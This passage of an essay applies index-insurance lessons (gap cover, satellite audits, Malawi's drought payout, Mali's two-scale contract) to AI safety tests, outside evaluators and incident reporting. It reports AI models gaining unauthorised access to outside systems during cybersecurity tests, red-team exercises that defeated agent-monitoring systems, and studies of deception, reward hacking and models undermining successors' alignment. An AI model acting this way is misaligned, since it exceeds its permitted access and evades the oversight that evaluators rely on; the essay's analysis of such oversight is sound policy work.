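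In an invented example, a buyer loses 100 in 5 per cent of years. An index contract pays 100 in three-fifths of those years, and in another 1 per cent of years when there is no loss. Ordinary insurance and gap cover require inspections, so each costs 50 per cent more than its average payout, while index cover costs 20 per cent more.

| | Average payment | Price | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary insurance** | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
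| **Index cover** | 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| **Gap cover** | 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| **Index and gap cover together** | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |

Both approaches cover every loss, but the combination has less overhead because inspectors visit after only two losses in five. The combination costs slightly more because the buyer also pays for false alarms.

Gap cover brings back some moral hazard because it leaves a farmer no financial reason to save a struggling crop in years when the index doesn't pay. Covering only part of the gap preserves some of that incentive. Gatzert and Kellner (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Gap Insurance With Respect to Basis Risk*, note that earlier research found gains from gap cover using the mean and variance of results. Variance is a poor guide to rare catastrophes, so those gains may not hold for the worst AI harms.

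For AI harms that money can repair, liability insurance could pay, after a court case, for losses that a faster index contract left uncovered. For harms that money can't repair, the nearest equivalent is a basic precaution that applies even to models that pass the test. In the earlier invented example, 8,930 models passed and 20 of them were dangerous. If each dangerous model would do $1 billion of harm, a precaution that prevented half of that harm would be worth up to $1.1 million per passing model.

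### Audits of a disputed index

An insurer can also keep the index and send inspectors only when someone disputes it. *Improving the quality of index insurance with a satellite-based conditional audit contract* (Flatnes, Carter and Mercovich, 2018) simulated this for rice farmers in north-eastern Tanzania. The researchers asked 323 farmers about their harvests from 2003 to 2012, grouped the fields into ten zones, and built an index from satellite measurements of vegetation.

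The index detected most bad years but measured their severity poorly. Of the 25 cases in which a zone's yield fell more than 5 per cent below its average, the index classed only three as good years. But in the four cases where yields fell by more than 25 per cent, it never predicted a loss above 20 per cent. This may be because rice in a drought reduces grain production first and uses the remaining water to stay alive, so a failed field can still look green.

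Under the simulated contract, farmers could request an audit if their zone's loss exceeded the satellite payout by more than a set margin. If the audit confirmed a larger loss, the insurer would raise the payment and pay for the audit. Otherwise the farmers would pay for it, which discourages careless requests. With a margin of 15 per cent of the average yield, the two worst cases on record received full compensation.

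The margin matters because audits cost money. If audits were free, farmers should request one for any shortfall, but if each cost 10 per cent of the sum insured, a margin of about 10 per cent worked well. That margin reduced the protection lost to index errors in below-average years from 79 to 43 per cent. With moderate risk aversion, the average farmer would pay 22 per cent more than the expected payout for the contract with audits, compared with 12 per cent more for the satellite index alone. But if farmers requested audits over trivial differences, the contract could leave them worse off than they would be without audits.

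These results are somewhat optimistic because Flatnes and colleagues built and tested the index on the same 74 observations and assumed that farmers knew their zone's average yield exactly. Audits also don't correct false alarms, since no farmer would request one after being overpaid. The satellite contract overpaid noticeably 15 per cent of the time.

An insurer needs a rule for when complaints justify an inspection. UC Davis (2017) describes a contract under which farmers could send a text message if they had received no payment but believed local yields were below 60 per cent of normal. If more than 30 per cent of the farmers complained, the company had to conduct an audit. The contract's index combined several measures, but it would still have failed to trigger for an estimated 13 per cent of severe losses. UC Davis' *Innovations in Index Insurance* warns that frequent audits would undercut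 the savings from using an index. A design for Zambia by IRI, a climate research institute at Columbia University, therefore targets yield audits at places where the weather index fails to capture farmers' risk.

Audits are harder to start in AI safety because there may be nobody to complain. Farmers can see their own fields, but a dangerous model that has passed its tests may not have harmed anyone yet, and its developer has no reason to dispute the pass. Random audits would be inefficient. In the invented example, checking 5 per cent of the 8,930 passing models would take about 450 audits to find one dangerous model. If employees or outside evaluators instead raised concerns about 60 per cent of the dangerous models that passed and 2 per cent of the harmless ones, auditing those models would take 190 audits and cover 12 dangerous models. Charging for mistaken requests would be a bad idea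 here because it would deter worried employees.

False alarms are easier to dispute than misses, because developers have a strong interest in disputing them and the EU AI Act already allows it. If developers were the only ones who could start an audit, audits would correct false alarms but not misses.

### Malawi's 90-day maize

Malawi's drought insurance shows that an audit can correct a missed payout, but that the correction can take a long time. The government bought a policy for the 2015–16 growing season from the insurance arm of African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency. The trigger was a computer model's estimate of how many people a drought had affected, and that estimate was too low for a payout. The government's own estimate was much higher.

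African Risk Capacity (2016) found that the model had worked as designed and that its satellite rainfall data agreed with ground measurements. The error was the assumption that farmers grew a maize variety that takes 120 to 140 days to mature. Household surveys showed that many had switched to a 90-day variety, and the season's rainfall pattern was particularly bad for it. With the crop assumption corrected, the model gave a reasonable picture of the drought and triggered a payout of about $8.1 million under an amended policy.

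African Risk Capacity announced the payout on 14 November 2016, about seven months after Malawi declared a national emergency. In *The wrong model for resilience*, the charity ActionAid calls the policy a failed experiment. It puts the premium at $5 million and the number of people short of food at 6.7 million. The payout came to about $1.20 for each of those people. The insurer drew the narrower lesson that it should more carefully check the data countries supply.

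The rainfall measurements were accurate throughout, but the link between rainfall and harm changed because farmers changed what they planted. The same could happen to an accurate test of an AI model if attackers changed their methods or businesses gave the model more authority. In the earlier bell-curve example, dangerous models averaged 60 points and a threshold of 50 missed 16 of 100. If better tools made weaker models dangerous, and the dangerous group's average fell to 55, the same threshold would miss 31. Lowering it to 45 would bring the misses back to 16 but raise false alarms from 1,571 to 3,055, because the scores of dangerous and harmless models would be closer together.

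Regular recalibration would mean checking these assumptions on a fixed schedule instead of after a disaster. Malawi's correction also went only in the policyholder's favour. An insurer that always corrected its misses but never its overpayments would have to raise its premiums. An AI developer is tempted to do the opposite, correcting false alarms and leaving misses alone. Disclosure helps outsiders check for this, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists near the beginning the changes to its thresholds for automated research and new weapons. A stronger safeguard would be to apply the old and new thresholds to the same past models and publish both sets of results.

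### Two scales in Mali

Cotton farmers in Mali wanted insurance based on the average yield of their own village cooperative, because a village could have a terrible year while the surrounding zone did well. Insurers were unlikely to agree because a cooperative had only 20 to 30 members, many of them related, who could under-report their yields or neglect the crop together.

The index insurance research initiative I4 (2014) describes a compromise devised by Ghada Elabed and colleagues. In their example, a village would receive a payment if its own yield fell below 750 kilograms per hectare and the yield of its zone, about ten cooperatives, was below 900. A village could cheat on its own yield but would have little influence over the zone's. The researchers calculated that this contract would leave 7 per cent of bad village years without a payment, compared with 45 per cent under a contract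 based on the zone alone at the same premium.

Adding a condition usually increases misses. The Malian design avoids this because the village index follows the loss closely and the zone condition is lenient, so it rarely blocks a genuine claim. But the 7 per cent was calculated from yield data, not measured in the field. When the researchers offered the contract in 2011, 16 of 58 cooperatives bought it, some at a discount. A military coup in March 2012 cut the project short before the researchers could find out how well the contract worked.

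A second index for AI should protect the public against false passes, rather than the insurer against false claims, as in Mali. The developer's own detailed test could be combined with a cruder one run by outsiders, and safeguards would apply if either test indicated danger.

### When two tests disagree

Suppose two tests each miss 40 per cent of dangerous models and raise a false alarm for 10 per cent of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, acting on either alarm cuts the miss rate to 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, but raises the false-alarm rate to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. Acting only when both tests raise an alarm cuts the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent but raises the miss rate to 64 per cent.

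Tests that share a fault tend to miss the same models. With a miss rate of m for each test and a correlation of ρ between their misses, the chance that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

At a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28 per cent. The table applies the same correlation to false alarms and keeps the earlier assumptions that one model in a hundred is dangerous and a delay costs $20 million.

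| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Average cost per model, $1 billion at stake | Average cost per model, $10 billion at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One test** | 40% | 10% | $6.1 million | $42.1 million |
| **Either alarm, independent errors** | 16% | 19% | $5.5 million | $19.9 million |
| **Either alarm, correlation 0.5** | 28% | 14.5% | $5.8 million | $31.0 million |
| **Both alarms, independent errors** | 64% | 1% | $6.7 million | $64.3 million |
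| **Both alarms, correlation 0.5** | 52% | 5.5% | $6.4 million | $53.2 million |

Acting when either test raises an alarm is the better rule at both stakes, but with $10 billion at stake it is barely better than delaying every model, at a cost of $20 million each. A correlation of 0.5 between the tests halves the benefit of the second, and a perfect correlation would remove it. Two sets of written questions may well fail together, because a model that recognises one as a test will probably recognise the other. A written test and a laboratory trial share fewer faults, as do a test before release and monitoring afterwards.

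### Graded and provisional responses

A graded response makes the exact position of a threshold less important. In the original bell-curve test, a regulator could phase in the $20 million of safeguards evenly between 40 and 60 points, the average scores of harmless and dangerous models, instead of requiring them all at 50. A two-point error would then change the required safeguards by $2 million, whereas with a single threshold it could change them by the full $20 million.

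On simple averages, grading does slightly worse than a single threshold. Dangerous models receive 80 per cent of the full safeguards instead of 84 per cent, and harmless ones bear 20 per cent of the cost instead of 16 per cent. Grading does better when developers can manipulate the score. Suppose lowering a score by five points costs a developer $10 million. With a single threshold at 50, a developer whose model scores 54 would pay this to avoid $20 million of safeguards. If every developer with a score between 50 and 55 did so, dangerous models would receive only 69 per cent of the full safeguards. With graded safeguards, lowering the score by five points saves at most $5 million, so no developer would do it, and dangerous models would still receive 80 per cent.

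Another option is to take a small, reversible precaution after an alarm and wait for better evidence before deciding on a larger one, much as a bond payout can be held in escrow. OpenAI did roughly this with its Astra model in 2026, when it extended its monitoring 25 days before confirming the Critical rating.

Suppose an alarm from either of two independent tests leads to a short hold that costs $2 million. During the hold, investigators identify 95 per cent of dangerous models and clear 95 per cent of harmless ones, and only the models they don't clear face the full delay. With $1 billion at stake, the average cost per model falls from $5.5 million to $2.8 million. But the investigators wrongly clear about four dangerous models, which raises the number of misses from 16 to 20. With $10 billion at stake, the extra misses cost more than the hold saves, and the average cost rises from $19.9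 million to $20.9 million.

The result also depends on the hold preventing all harm while it lasts and on the investigation being quick, but Malawi's investigation took months. If a hold expires automatically, a developer can wait it out by cooperating slowly, so the hold should stay in place until the investigators have an answer.

### Who checks the developers' measurements

Audits and confirmations both need an independent party with access to the evidence. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers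 every use of a model, and testing the model alone can't assess those procedures.

METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's risk report shows the limits of the older arrangement. Jurkovic and colleagues based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The publication of such a critical conclusion is some evidence that the veto did not soften the review, although readers would never have learned of a review that Anthropic blocked.

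Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

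A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The terms differ between projects:

| Assessor and company | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic, misalignment review** | Internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
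| **METR at Anthropic, research-speed assessment** | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| **METR at Anthropic, since October 2026** | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Six staff for four months | Agreed scope; Apollo may explain its limits publicly |
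| **Transluce at OpenAI** | On site for six weeks | Covers OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project that bears most directly on basis risk. Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted), in effect auditing the tests' construct validity. The Apollo team will look for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors, and will examine whether training encourages such attempts and whether any reasoning behind them would be detectable.

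Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The criticism seems fair, because assessors with a fixed scope can check the measurements they have agreed to check, but a miss is most likely where nobody thought to look. Apollo Research's right to explain the conditions of its work publicly, which it describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), partly compensates, because readers can then tell whether assessors found no problem or had no way to find one.

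Even when an evaluator has good access, the public may not see the evidence. In its November 2026 assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, so they have to trust METR's judgement on the disputed question of whether the pace of research had doubled.

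Outside reviewers can still change what a company publishes. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) issued a second version of its review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Reviewers can also test the instruments. METR lists two exercises in 2026, at Anthropic in March and OpenAI in October, in which people spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Both found new weaknesses.

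METR now has staff or agreements at both companies, which makes its results easier to compare but means that one blind spot could affect both. Evaluators, like tests, add less information when they share the same weaknesses, so a second organisation with different methods adds more than a second team with the same ones. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

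### Incident reports as loss data

Even independent assessors can't measure a trigger's miss rate without records of harm. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that the most serious risks often emerge only after release, and that private companies hold most of the information about what happens then. An incident reporting system would collect this information from developers, users and others in a common format.

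*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines incidents to include near misses as well as events that caused harm. It found only four jurisdictions that had reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. China's 2023 rules require providers to report illegal content to the government and give users a way to report problems. The EU duty it describes, which covers serious incidents, had not yet taken effect. California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents and also provides a hotline for the public.

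These duties would produce uneven data. A count of illegal posts is a poor measure of financial or physical damage, and a law that covers only serious incidents yields few cases. Voluntary databases accept a wider range of incidents but often lack the details needed to learn from them. Estimating a miss rate would require each report to record which model was involved, whether its safety trigger had been met beforehand, what precautions were in place and how much harm resulted.

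Companies may also withhold reports that could lead to a fine. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both learning and punishment, because the two call for different designs. American aviation separates them by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a voluntary reporting system for the aviation regulator. NASA can promise anonymity and some protection from liability. AI could have a similar channel for near misses, alongside compulsory reports of serious harm.

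Even a company searching its own records can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, it discovered that it had overlooked some transcripts, which contained the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

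The four incidents are weak data for estimating a rate because they are not independent. They all occurred in tests from the same supplier, where a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The rate also depends on what counts as an opportunity for harm. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The first figure is closer to the risk in a cybersecurity test with internet access, because most of the 481 million transcripts came from other kinds of work.

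Comparing reports from two separate channels can help estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose that developers report 60 incidents, users report 40, and 24 appear on both lists. Developers reported 24 of the 40 incidents that users reported, or 60 per cent. If they report the same share of all incidents, the total is 60/0.6, or 100. The two lists contain 76 different incidents, so about 24 went unreported. Ecologists use this method to count animals. It underestimates the total if conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, which seems probable for AI.

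A regulator can find misses from reports of harm alone, but not false alarms. To find false alarms, it would also need to know how often developers' triggers were met and no harm followed, and how widely people used the models involved.
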